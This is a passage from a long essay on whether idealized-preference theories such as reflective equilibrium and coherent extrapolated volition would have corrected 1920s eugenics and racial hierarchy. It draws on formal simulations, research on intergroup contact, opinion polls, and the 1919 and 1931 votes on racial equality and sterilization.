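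That increase overstates how far people would come to agree. Many of the random starting sets of judgments contradicted themselves, and a set that contradicts itself cannot be compatible with any other. Some of the improvement came from people removing contradictions in their own views rather than moving closer to each other. The procedure also made 17 percent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

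Freivogel then tried all 2,186 possible starting sets on each of 30 sets of arguments. In the median case, 870 starting sets reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different ones. This is good evidence against critics who say that reflective equilibrium can justify as many views as people bring to it. But in all 30 cases, each of the seven sentences was part of some equilibrium while its negation was part of another. If one of the seven had been "doctors may sterilize an inmate who refuses", perfectly consistent people would still have disagreed about it.

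Most of this variety came from the starting judgments. A single starting set led to results that covered every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 runs. Freivogel does not think the variety undermines the method, because people who discover that others have reached very different equilibria should take that as a reason to keep revising. His model leaves out such discoveries. They might have helped the physician, but only if he had met people who disagreed with him and taken them seriously.

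### Ignoring the starting judgments

Giving poor starting judgments no weight would not solve the problem, because any single principle that is consistent with itself would then make an optimal theory. "Doctors may sterilize an inmate who refuses" would be as good a theory as its denial. Freivogel proved this result in his doctoral thesis, *Virtuously Circular* (2023). If someone accepts all of a principle's consequences and nothing else, *S* is 1 because there is only one principle, and *A* is 1 because the judgments match the theory exactly. When *f* is zero, the other two weights add up to 1, so the score is 1, the highest possible, whatever those two weights are.

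The proof relies partly on a flaw that Freivogel himself points out in the measure of systematicity. A single principle gets the maximum score even if hardly anything follows from it. A better measure would rule out many trivial theories by favouring principles with more consequences, but this would not help the physician. Sentences 1 and 3 have equally many consequences in his example, and a principle can apply very widely and still be unjust. Without starting judgments, nothing in the formula favours a just theory over an unjust one.

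A smaller weight would at least let people move further from where they started. Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on the weights. Freivogel tested the complaint in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures on 11,250 set-ups. One only streamlines the starting judgments into a minimal set of principles. The other leaves consistent judgments alone and drops one at random if they conflict. With some weights, the model did no better than these procedures, or did worse. With most of the weight on account and systematicity, it moved further from the starting judgments, kept fewer contradictions and found simpler theories.

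Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative if people choose the weights well. His results support this, but a large change in someone's views is not necessarily an improvement. The physician would change his views a great deal if he followed sentence 1 to its conclusion and decided that his private patients had no right to refuse an operation either. It is also unclear how far the results apply to other set-ups. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compared four versions of the model and drew no general conclusions about performance, because the model's behaviour depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences.

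### Why people with the same start can diverge

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a different model, which suggests that people who start with the same values might still end up disagreeing. The paper introduces the model with an example about eugenics. Someone believes in maximizing average well-being, hears an argument that eugenics would do this, and feels that the conclusion is wrong. She can ignore the feeling, put the question off, change her principle, or change how strictly she applies it. Reflective equilibrium allows all four responses and has no rule for choosing among them.

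Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated ten people who face such choices repeatedly. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and each principle consists of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. Each person considers the cases one by one and makes one of the four moves whenever an intuition conflicts with their principle. The rules guarantee that everyone reaches an equilibrium. When the ten people started with different principles, they reached nearly ten different equilibria. They agreed more when they all started with the same principle, but they still diverged, especially when they had intuitions about many cases, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently.

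The group did well only when its members also considered the cases in the same order, agreed on which features mattered most, had the same number of intuitions and tended to resolve conflicts in the same way. The simulated people may diverge somewhat more than real people would, because they can never reopen a decided case and so their early decisions have a lasting influence. Still, two physicians with identical values in 1925 could have reached different conclusions about sterilization because one happened to think about vaccination first.

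Real communities agree more than these simulated ones, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that this is because people influence one another. One of their examples is legal precedent, which obliges judges to follow earlier decisions on the same subject. Precedent made American courts more consistent on sterilization by leading judges to accept Holmes's mistake in *Buck v. Bell*. Several state courts had struck down sterilization laws before that 1927 decision, but afterward judges had a Supreme Court ruling to follow.

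### What random sentences leave out

The sentences in all these simulations have no content, so none is more plausible than its negation. Some real moral judgments may be much more plausible than their negations. Nearly everyone in 1925 thought that cruelty was wrong and wanted a say over what happened to his or her own body. If these convictions bear on enough other questions, most people who made their views consistent might have ended up opposing forced sterilization. But the belief that individuals owe sacrifices to the public was also widespread, especially so soon after a world war, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Because the simulations use random sentences, they can't show which would have prevailed.

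They don't help with racial hierarchy either, where much depends on how sincerely people held the creed Myrdal described. Freivogel acknowledges in his thesis that whether reflection improves a view enough to justify it depends on the particular situation, and that randomly generated examples cannot settle this. A better test would use the recorded convictions of people from the 1920s, but it would need many more than seven sentences. Freivogel mentions a philosopher's detailed defence of a single principle about precaution that involved over a hundred elements. A model of that size would have more than 3¹⁰⁰ possible sets of judgments, far too many for a computer to check one by one.

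## Adding experience, contact and time to think

The physician cannot tell which of his conflicting judgments to give up, perhaps because he knows the inmates only as a member of the board. An idealized physician would also understand the inmates' perspective. In Firth's and Brandt's theories, he would imagine it vividly, and in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), he would come to understand it over years of further life.

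Firth required imagination because people sometimes decline to judge a moral question when they cannot picture what is at stake. If prejudice is largely a failure of imagination, it should disappear once someone knows what it is like to be its target. Brandt drew on the psychology of conditioning to argue that some desires and aversions come from generalizing from untypical examples. Suppose the only Italian a boy ever met beat him up, and he has disliked Italians since. If he keeps reminding himself as an adult that most Italians have never hurt anyone, the dislike should fade.

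Experiments give this idea mixed support. In 2016 the psychologist Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine short exercises on 6,321 people. One was a vivid story in which a white man attacks the reader and a Black man comes to the rescue. All nine exercises weakened people's automatic preference for white faces, but none had any effect a few hours or days later. Brandt's procedure calls for repetition, so single sessions do not test it fairly. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had more success in Miami the same year. Their canvassers spent about ten minutes asking voters to recall a time when others judged them for being different, then compare it with how people treat transgender people. The voters' prejudice fell and was still lower three months later.

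### Whether one person can take in every life

The philosopher David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that one person may be unable to have vivid knowledge of every life. He claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to live another without bias. A physician who spent forty years as a planter would bring a planter's outlook to the life of a field hand, and living those two lives in the reverse order might make him a different man. To avoid this, the advisor would have to forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be nothing like living it, and that the process might drive the advisor mad.

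The timing of the idealization matters too, since idealizing the physician at thirty may produce different advice from idealizing him at fifty. Sobel also worries that an advisor with far greater powers might think his actual self better off dead, as a healthy person might think about life after a severe brain injury. If greater powers make an ordinary mind look pitiful to the physician, he is unlikely to gain respect for the inmates, whose minds he already considers deficient.

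Rosati's objection concerns character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". On her view, anyone who could appreciate both lives from the inside would have too little personality of his own to prefer either. Rosati adds that an advisor may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks. The physician's advisor could not grasp what an inmate feels without more empathy than the physician has, and this empathy might change the advisor's mind more than the information would. The procedure would then have improved his character as well as his knowledge, and Rosati doubts that the actual person needs to care what such an advisor wants.

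Norlin replies that Rosati never shows that such an advisor is impossible, and that a theory could require only as much knowledge as the person can hold. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author offer a different defense of CEV. An AI could simulate many versions of the physician, starting from different ages and following different paths, and let them vote and bargain as a parliament. One might spend ten years as an inmate while another ran the institution. No member would have to live every life, but none could compare all the lives either, and the result would depend on which versions were included. A parliament mostly of doctors and planters would probably keep the physician's policies.

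### White soldiers and Black platoons

Actual contact is easier to study than perfect imagination, and the US Army provided a case in 1945. The Army was segregated, and in a wartime survey cited by Stars and Stripes (2021), 75 percent of white soldiers from the North and 85 percent from the South thought Black and white soldiers should be separate. When the infantry ran short of men during the last winter of the war in Europe, the Army accepted about 2,600 Black volunteers, formed them into platoons under white officers, and added the platoons to white companies in eleven divisions.

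That May and June, Army researchers questioned about 250 white officers and sergeants from 24 companies in seven of the divisions, according to Battle Order's *What'd White U.S. Soldiers think of Mixed Race Units?* (2025). Nearly two-thirds said they had disliked the idea at first. After serving with the Black platoons, 77 percent felt more favourable and nobody felt less so. The researchers also asked white enlisted men how they would feel about belonging to a company with both Black and white platoons.

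| Where the white soldier served | Would dislike it very much |
|---|---|
| In a company with a Black platoon | 7% |
| In the same regiment as such a company | 20% |
| In the same division but another regiment | 24% |
| In a unit with no mixed companies | 62% |

Few of these men had chosen their companies, so the difference is unlikely to come from tolerant soldiers seeking out Black comrades. But the Army did not distribute the platoons at random, and only 80 of the men in the table served in mixed companies. The Black soldiers were volunteers, some of whom had given up a sergeant's rank to fight, and white soldiers may have seen them as exceptions. The mixed companies also kept Black and white men in separate platoons. A white soldier could approve of this arrangement in battle and still want segregated schools at home.

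### Seventy years of research on contact

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, share goals and cooperate, and when authorities, law or custom support the contact. The Army's experiment met these conditions fairly well, since the men held similar ranks, fought the same enemy and were under orders to work together.

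Later research appeared to support Allport strongly. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies with some 250,000 participants. In 94 percent of the studies, people with more contact were less prejudiced. The effect appeared even without Allport's conditions, though they seemed to strengthen it. But only 5 percent of the studies were experiments. In the rest, the effect might have appeared because tolerant people sought more contact.

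Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, therefore accepted only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured prejudice at least a day after it began, and found 27. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of these, but larger studies showed smaller effects, which suggests that researchers had left small studies with disappointing results unpublished. Researchers had published their analysis plans in advance for three of the experiments, and the average effect in those three was close to zero. None of the 27 tested the effect of interracial contact on people over twenty-five, so they offer little direct guidance about a physician of fifty.

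Two later reviews cover many more experiments. Lowe's *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025) covers 41 experiments whose designers had registered their main measures beforehand. Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* (2026) also includes unregistered experiments, but only those in which people met in person. The table gives the average reduction in prejudice in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

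| Review | Evidence | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly not experiments | 0.43 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 experiments | 0.39 (0.25 for race, ethnicity, religion and immigration) |
| Lowe | 41 registered experiments | 0.08 |
| Clochard | 61 experiments | 0.29 (0.15 in registered ones) |

Lowe's figure is about the same as raising support from 50 to 54 percent. The true average effect of deliberate contact programmes is probably closer to his estimate and Clochard's figure for registered experiments than to the older estimates. An effect of that size is worth having in a school, but it would not change most eugenicists' views.

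Longer contact does not clearly help. The Norwegian army randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks. Those who lived with members of ethnic minorities thought better of immigrants' work ethic, but they were no more likely to say that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Corno, La Ferrara and Burns (2022) found that living with a Black roommate at a South African university made white students' automatic associations with Black people much less negative, but did not change their associations between race and academic ability. The physician could become fond of a Black colleague and still believe that the races differ in intelligence.

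He might also treat the colleague as an exception. Lowe finds that contact changes how people treat the individuals they have met more than how they treat the whole group. In an experiment in Iraq, Christian footballers in mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely than other players to be training with Muslims six months later, but no more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul.

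Contact in ordinary life may do even less. In *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact*, Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 33,348 people in 31 sets of surveys, each of which had questioned the same people at least three times. The usual statistical model showed contact improving attitudes, but two models that control better for lasting differences between people showed no such effect. For example, an authoritarian person may avoid and dislike outsiders in every survey, which can make it look as if a lack of contact had caused the dislike.

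### Contact without equality

The American South had centuries of interracial contact. In 1920 nearly a third of Virginians were Black, and the legislators who passed the Racial Integrity Act had probably dealt with Black people almost every day of their lives. Before them, slaveholders had grown up in houses where enslaved women nursed the children. Some of these relationships were affectionate, but people can feel affection for a servant and still think she should remain one.

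Contact between Black and white southerners lacked equal status more than it lacked cooperation. They often worked side by side, but almost never as equals, and law and custom supported the inequality. A Black man who behaved as a white man's equal risked violence, so white people mostly saw deference from Black people and could mistake it for their nature. Allport did not expect this kind of contact to help, and he warned that casual contact alone could mean "the more contact the more trouble".

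Recent experiments cannot settle how much these conditions matter. Lowe finds that programmes meeting all four of Allport's conditions work no better than others, and in Clochard's review the programmes with common goals had smaller effects. But authorities had approved the contact in 26 of the 27 experiments that Paluck, Green and Green reviewed, and no modern researcher would randomly assign people to a system like segregation. A few experiments in which researchers varied one condition do support Allport. In India, Lowe found that playing cricket on the same team as men of other castes improved relations, while playing against them did not.

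A physician's contact with inmates is as unequal as a planter's with field hands, since he decides whether they have an operation and they have no power over him. Contact seems to reduce prejudice against disabled people more than it reduces other prejudices. But Albert Priddy, who ran the institution where Carrie Buck lived, saw its inmates constantly and still campaigned for the law that allowed Virginia to sterilize her. In Britain, daily contact helped Tredgold and Gill see that the Eugenics Society's figures were wrong, but a doctor can see that without thinking that patients have a right to refuse sterilization.

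An AI that gave the physician more experience would therefore have to choose what kind. If it extended his life under the laws of 1925, he would meet Black people as servants and inmates as cases. He might well change his mind if it placed him among both groups as an equal, but its designers would first have to decide that equal contact was the right kind of experience. Few educated people in 1925 would have chosen it, so a procedure meant to be neutral between their values would need some other reason to do so.

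### How opinion changed after 1940

White Americans' views on race changed enormously. In 1942, 32 percent of white respondents told pollsters that Black and white children should go to the same schools. By 1995, 96 percent did. Views changed more slowly in some areas. According to ThinkProgress, a 1948 Gallup poll found that 63 percent of adults favoured keeping Black and white soldiers apart, three years after the Army's encouraging survey.

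In 1958, when Gallup first asked about marriages between white and Black people, 4 percent of Americans approved. Approval rose to 20 percent in 1968, 36 percent in 1978, 48 percent in 1991, 64 percent in 1997 and 94 percent in 2021. The physician, born around 1875, would have been about 83 at the first poll and about 122 in 1997, when Gallup first found majority approval.

A trend like this can come from people changing their minds, or from older generations dying and younger ones taking their place. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh developed a simple way to separate the two in repeated surveys:

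*change* = *m*·*T* + *r*·*B*

Here *m* is the yearly change in attitude among people born in the same year, and *T* is the number of years between the first survey and the last. The second part measures replacement, where *r* is the difference in attitude between people born one year apart, and *B* is how many years later the average respondent in the last survey was born than the average respondent in the first. Suppose approval rises by 0.5 points a year within each generation, and people born a year later are 0.9 points more approving. If the surveys are twelve years apart and the average year of birth moves forward by ten years, the first part contributes 6 points and the second 9. Replacement then accounts for 60 percent of the change, although each generation has also become more tolerant.

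In 1988 Firebaugh and Kenneth Davis applied this method to white Americans' prejudice against Black people between 1972 and 1984, and found that both processes had reduced it. Nicholas Danigelis, Melissa Hardy and Stephen Cutler found in 2007 that Americans over sixty had also changed their social and political attitudes over the previous three decades, usually towards more tolerance and often as much as younger adults had.

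In 2020, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey analysed surveys that had interviewed the same Americans three times at two-year intervals. If people change their minds, the second interview should predict the third better than the first does, because it is more recent. If they have settled views and their answers just vary slightly from day to day, the first two interviews should predict the third equally well. Most of the 183 attitudes and behaviours they examined fitted the second pattern better. Lasting change was uncommon, though more likely among young adults and on prominent public issues such as gay rights. They may have missed slow changes because the surveys covered only four years, but the study suggests that time alone does not change adults' views much.

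This matters because idealizing one person's preferences does not produce a new generation. A child in 1960 could absorb a belief in racial equality from school or television before forming firm views. The physician can learn the same facts, but he has to fit them into convictions he has held for decades. Brandt's theory would even count the most persistent of these convictions as rational. Much of the twentieth century's progress may have come from people who never had the prejudice.

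CEV extrapolates everyone alive, so in 1925 it would include children as well as the physician, but this helps less than one might hope. Most of the adults in Gallup's 1958 poll had been alive in 1925 and had since lived through thirty-three years together, including a war against Nazi Germany. Almost all of them still disapproved of interracial marriage. They lacked full information, though, and an extrapolation could run much longer than thirty-three years. It could also predict how later generations would influence their elders, as the civil rights movement influenced older Americans. But it would then rely on people who had not yet grown up, and their values would depend on the upbringing the AI predicted for them.

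### Reflection and reasoning skill

Perhaps the physician needs to think better rather than live longer. But skilled reasoners may just be better at defending what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues seemed to confirm this in an experiment with 1,111 Americans, first circulated in 2013. Participants read a small table of results and had to work out whether a skin cream had made a rash better or worse. People who were good with numbers did better at this. When the same numbers described gun bans and crime, they did much better than others mainly if the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate were the most divided.

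Later studies have not confirmed this. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and did not find that numerate people were more biased. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. This supports idealization somewhat, because making the physician cleverer need not make him more stubborn. But if skill is not associated with bias, making him cleverer would not remove his bias either.

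Evidence about race is more direct. In 2016 the sociologist Geoffrey Wodtke compared white Americans' scores on a short vocabulary test with their racial attitudes, using surveys from 1972 to 2010. People with higher scores expressed less prejudice and were more likely to support integration in principle, but they were no more likely to support most of the policies meant to bring it about. The link between verbal ability and tolerance emerged only gradually. This suggests that able people were quicker to learn the respectable opinion of their time, which among doctors in 1925 often favored eugenics.

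### Deliberation with other people

Deliberative polls come closer to the "grown up farther together" part of CEV. The political scientist James Fishkin designed them to show what a public would think if it had time and good information. Organizers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a few days to talk in moderated groups and question experts. Then they repeat the survey.

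Deliberative polls can change opinions substantially. At a 2007 poll in Bulgaria about the Roma, a minority that many Bulgarians despise, the share of participants who wanted Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 percent. In 2019, about 500 American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing national issues. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. These changes are far larger than those in most contact experiments, but the meetings combined contact with information and argument, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Participants also knew that the organizers would ask them again, and some may have given the answers they thought a thoughtful person should give.

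Talking to like-minded people can have the opposite effect. In 1970 the psychologists David Myers and George Bishop grouped high-school students by their racial attitudes and had them discuss racial questions. The more prejudiced groups became more prejudiced and the less prejudiced groups became less so. If the physician spent an extra century reflecting with members of his medical society, he would probably become more certain of his views.

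A deliberative poll in 1925 would have been better than the medical society but worse than a modern poll. A fair random sample would have been about a tenth Black and would have included many recent immigrants. Some of them could have told the physician things about his quotas that he had never had to hear from an equal. But experts of the day would have written the briefing materials, and balanced materials on sterilization might have set Fisher against Punnett, both eugenicists. Carrie Buck would not have taken part, because organizers rarely draw their samples from institutions.

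## Whose preferences are counted, and with what weight

An AI that idealizes preferences has to start with the preferences of some population, as a deliberative poll does. Designers in 1925 could have chosen educated people in Europe and America, all the citizens of one country, or everyone alive, which is the population used in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

Yudkowsky would include everyone, partly because, he argues, the AI's programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. To test the idea, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what they would tell an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would refuse to obey the Qur'an or to consult only Muslims, so the best they can do is tell him to idealize everyone's wishes. Yudkowsky follows the same advice he would give the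 al-Qaeda programmers. He also wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who builds the AI.

He dislikes the suggestion that the preferences of wise and kind people should count for more, because someone would first have to decide who those people are, and programmers who did so would be taking over the world by proxy. In 1925, programmers might well have used an intelligence test to make that decision.

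Arbital adds that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. It leaves out animals and the dead, though the idealized living can decide to include them later. In 1925 it would have included the last surviving Americans born into slavery but not the millions of enslaved people who had died. A commenter on the same page doubts that this option stands out, since one could also weight people by their present influence or count everybody who has ever lived. Under equal weights, researchers, investors and regulators would lose most of their influence and might fight the project instead of cooperating.

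### The 1919 vote on racial equality

Two votes from the period give a rough idea of what counting a wider population would have changed. At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, Japan proposed adding racial equality to the covenant of the League of Nations. Its first draft would have obliged members to treat one another's nationals alike in law and in fact, whatever their race. The commission writing the covenant rejected this on 13 February. Japan then proposed a sentence for the preamble that no longer mentioned race and only endorsed the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. On 11 April eleven of the seventeen delegates voted for it, including those of France, Italy, Greece, Brazil and China. President Woodrow Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that it had failed because the vote was not unanimous. According to the broadcaster KQED, he had let other decisions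 through without unanimity.

Most of the delegates therefore supported a principle that the British and American delegations would not accept even in its weaker form. But the delegates represented governments, and most people in Africa and much of Asia lived under colonial rule without a delegate of their own. France voted for the proposal while ruling a large empire. Shimazu (1995), in *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference*, finds that Japan did not originally mean to demand equality for all races. Its government wanted a secure place among the great powers, better treatment for Japanese immigrants in the United States and the British dominions, and a way to defend its League policy against sceptics at home. That spring, Japanese troops and police were killing Koreans who demonstrated for independence.

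The opponents had practical motives too. Britain feared that the clause would open its dominions to non-white immigrants, and Australia, which had kept them out since 1901, objected most strongly. According to Shimazu, Wilson required a unanimous vote because he put creating the League ahead of almost everything else.

CEV's provisional rules, like Wilson's ruling, favour objectors, though less so when a measure only prevents something. Japan could describe its clause as preventing unequal treatment, while Australia could describe it as forcing a country to accept immigrants. Whether a few determined objectors could stop the clause might depend on which description the AI used.

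### The 1931 vote on sterilization

The British House of Commons in 1931 was a fair proxy for all the citizens of one country, because almost every adult had been able to vote since 1928. On 21 July 1931 Archibald Church, a Labour member, asked for leave to introduce the Eugenics Society's sterilization bill. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, includes his speech and the names of everyone who voted. The bill required consent from the patient, from a spouse, parent or guardian, and from the Board of Control, which supervised mental institutions, followed by a magistrate's approval. But Church told the House that he personally saw it as a first step towards compulsory sterilization. Members refused him leave by 167 votes to 89, and Aylward and McGuire count 130 Labour members among those who voted against him.

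Hyacinth Morgan, a Grenada-born doctor and Labour member, replied for the opponents. He attributed the rising number of defectives to better diagnosis, and blamed much mental deficiency on poverty, poor food and bad midwifery. He denied that someone with a child's understanding could consent. He warned that if the state could maim people for the good of others, it could also cut out the tongues of those who preached subversion. He pointed out that royal families carried haemophilia, yet he had never heard an expert recommend sterilizing them. But Morgan also had a low opinion of the people he was defending. He predicted that sterilized defectives would spread disease and endanger women and children, and he wanted to keep them segregated.

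Hansard doesn't record anyone's religion, but David Logan, the other teller for the opponents, was a Catholic from Liverpool. John Scurr and Sir James Sexton, Labour members who voted with him, were also Catholics. Hansen and King (2001) argue in *Eugenic Ideas, Political Interests, and Policy Variance* that the Catholic Church, which spoke for a small part of the population, increased its influence by allying with the labour movement. Some contemporaries thought members had voted no for fear of offending religious voters.

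Educated opinion was friendlier to the bill. The Bishop of Birmingham and H. G. Wells supported it, as New Zealand's Evening Post (1931) reported, and The Spectator's *The Sterilization Bill* called the problem of "the socially inadequate" ever more pressing. A government committee later heard sixty witnesses and in 1934 unanimously recommended voluntary sterilization. The health minister found its case persuasive but did nothing because he feared public opposition. British graduates elected twelve members of Parliament of their own, in addition to voting where they lived. Only four of the twelve took part in the 1931 vote, and three of them supported Church.

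On sterilization, then, the preferences of all British citizens might have been a better starting point than those of the educated class, though the evidence is thin. More than half of the 615 members of Parliament did not vote on the bill. It also had supporters on the left, such as the Labour member Ellen Wilkinson, and the journal *Mental Welfare* later listed the Labour Party's Women's Section among the organizations that favoured sterilization. Hart and Carr, in *Sterilization and the British Conservative party*, blame part of the campaign's failure on the Eugenics Society's poor political strategy. In Canada, doctors in Manitoba pressed for a sterilization law, which the provincial legislature rejected by a single vote in 1933, according to Kurbegović's *Eugenics in Manitoba and the Sterilization Controversy of 1933*.

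Counting more people's preferences would not have helped in the United States, judging by the *Fortune* poll. Hansen and King find that eugenic ideas were about equally strong in Britain and America, and that they became policy where they served politicians' interests. Many British workers suspected that sterilization was a weapon against their class, and they had a party to voice that suspicion. Their suspicion protected inmates but didn't require believing that inmates had rights, so a worker who became certain that nobody in his own family would be sterilized might have changed sides.

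### Arguments the opponents already had

A physician who reflected for long enough would also come across the arguments against his views, and several of the best appeared within a few years of 1925. In *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922), the English writer G. K. Chesterton mainly attacked the power eugenics gave to the state. He argued that "feeble-minded" was so vague that officials could lock up any sulky tramp or eccentric labourer. He thought eugenicists did not know what kind of person they wanted to breed and were asking for control of other people's bodies to find out. He accepted that heredity was real but thought it far too complicated for anyone to predict how a particular child would turn out. He also rejected the eugenicists' values, because he believed the rich had made people poor and now proposed to breed more useful workers instead of treating the poor better.

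The American lawyer Clarence Darrow, an agnostic, reached much the same conclusion in a 1926 magazine article, *The Eugenics Cult*. He rejected the eugenicists' factual claims because scientists knew too little about human heredity to breed for intelligence or character. He rejected their aim because nobody could say which kind of person was best. He also opposed giving anyone the power to control breeding, because those who held it would breed people to suit themselves. His values had been less firm in 1915, when newspapers quoted him as recommending chloroform for "unfit" children.

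Pope Pius XI disputed almost none of the eugenicists' factual claims. In the encyclical *Casti connubii*, dated 31 December 1930, he accepted that some couples would probably have defective children, and that it was often right to advise them not to marry. He objected to the eugenicists' values, because he held the family to be more sacred than the state, and to the power they would give the state. Public authorities, he wrote, have "no direct power over the bodies of their subjects", and may not injure someone who has committed no crime. No discovery in genetics could have refuted this. But Pius also denied that people had the right to mutilate their own bodies, which ruled out voluntary sterilization too. British Catholics therefore opposed even a voluntary law, for example in the Westminster Catholic Federation's *Objections to a permissive Bill to legalise the voluntary sterilization*.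 Some Catholics did dispute the facts. According to *Eugenics in context*, Halliday Sutherland, a Catholic doctor who had treated tuberculosis among the urban poor, blamed poverty and disease on social conditions rather than heredity.

W. E. B. Du Bois debated Lothrop Stoddard, the Harvard-trained author of *The Rising Tide of Color*, in Chicago on 17 March 1929 over whether Black Americans should be encouraged to seek cultural equality. Du Bois disputed the facts by pointing to what Black Americans had achieved since slavery. He also disputed the values, denying that civilization belonged to one race and attacking the laws and customs that held Black people back. When Stoddard's side warned of racial mixture, Du Bois could answer that white men had done most of the mixing. Stoddard proposed separate but equal institutions, citing racial difference rather than inferiority. Black people in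 the audience burst out laughing when he described equal railway carriages, because they knew the real ones were unequal.

Chesterton, Darrow and the Pope all opposed sterilization by the state, though they agreed about little else. That might be enough for CEV, which depends on whether people's wishes agree, whatever their reasons. Yet idealization could also weaken the opposition. If full information led Catholics to give up their faith, they might also give up the Pope's argument against sterilization, which applied to inmates whether or not they had been misdiagnosed.

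### What a wider population would have corrected

Counting everyone alive should correct racial hierarchy more reliably than it corrects eugenics, partly because a larger targeted group can block a policy with weaker objections. Suppose everyone in a targeted group, a share *s* of the population, objects to a policy, everyone else supports it, and the AI adds up the strengths of their wishes. The group can block the policy only if its members' average objection is more than (1 − *s*)/*s* times as strong as the average supporter's wish. Yudkowsky gives no such formula, but in his example 10 percent of humanity outweighs 60 percent, which would need a ratio above six.

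The table uses rough figures for the 1920s. It includes only non-white people as targets of racial hierarchy. Its share of people at risk of sterilization comes from a British estimate of 300,000 "mental defectives", a little under 1 percent of the population.

| Starting population | Targets of racial hierarchy | Strength they need | Targets of sterilization | Strength they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
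| **Educated Western opinion** | Very few | Very high | Almost none | Very high |
| **All Americans** | 10% | 9 times | 1% | 99 times |
| **Everyone alive** | About two-thirds | Half | 1% | 99 times |

Counting everyone in the world instead of only Americans turns the targets of white supremacy from a minority into a majority, but people with disabilities remain as outnumbered as before. Weighting preferences by strength could help them, since an inmate may object to an operation far more than 99 times as strongly as a taxpayer wants it. But it can also favour persecutors such as Plecker, who felt very strongly about racial purity. In a 2023 addition to Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts a related objection from Thomas Cederborg to a scheme in which people bargain over the outcome and, if they fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random as dictator. The objection is that a small group that truly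 wanted to hurt others could demand large concessions in return for not doing so.

Few people outside the West wanted to preserve white supremacy, but many had hierarchies of their own. Japan ruled Korea, and caste divided India. In Brazil, which prided itself on racial mixture, the director of the National Museum predicted in 1911 that mixing would make the Black population disappear within a century. When writers in Brazilian newspapers argued about Japan's proposal in 1919, those on both sides often described Japanese immigrants as impossible to assimilate.

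These hierarchies conflict, however, because each puts a different group on top. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis cancel each other out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because they loved everyone. Nearly everyone would want their own group kept off the bottom, and equal treatment is the obvious way to satisfy them all. This argument is weaker for a hierarchy inside one country, such as caste, which people elsewhere have little reason to oppose.

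The preferences of eugenicists in different countries did not cancel out in this way, since every society has people with disabilities. São Paulo had a eugenics society in 1918, and India had one by 1921. In China, the sociologist Pan Guangdan, who had studied in the United States, promoted eugenics during the 1920s. Japan passed a sterilization law in 1940 and a broader one in 1948. Under the 1948 law, surgeons sterilized about 25,000 people, some 16,500 of them without consent. Du Bois, who had defended racial equality well in Chicago, wrote in 1932 that the least intelligent and least fit Black Americans were having the most children.

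Not everyone who supported eugenics supported coercion. The Mexican state of Veracruz passed a sterilization law in 1932, but Latin American eugenicists generally preferred hygiene, care for mothers and medical checks before marriage. Many believed that better living conditions would improve heredity itself.

Most of the world's two billion people had probably never heard of eugenics. They were largely peasants who depended on their children for labour and for support in old age, and few of them would probably have welcomed compulsory sterilization. The nearest evidence is from India, where anger at the forced sterilizations of the 1970s helped bring down the government in the 1977 election. But those operations threatened ordinary families, and peasants might have cared much less about a law that applied only to the inmates of institutions.

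### Equal weight as a premise

Much of this correction depends on an egalitarian decision to count a Korean farmer's preferences as much as a Boston physician's. In CEV, as in Railton's standard of rightness, equal weighting is part of the theory rather than derived from the physician's preferences. If an AI built on either theory had rejected racial hierarchy in 1925, its designers would have supplied part of that answer by weighting people equally.

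Designers in the 1920s would probably not have chosen equal weights. Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep most Black citizens from voting, and Britain gave university graduates a second vote. The League of Nations' covenant placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of other countries because their peoples were supposedly not ready to govern themselves. Well-meaning designers might have applied the same reasoning to the AI and let colonial officials speak for the colonies.

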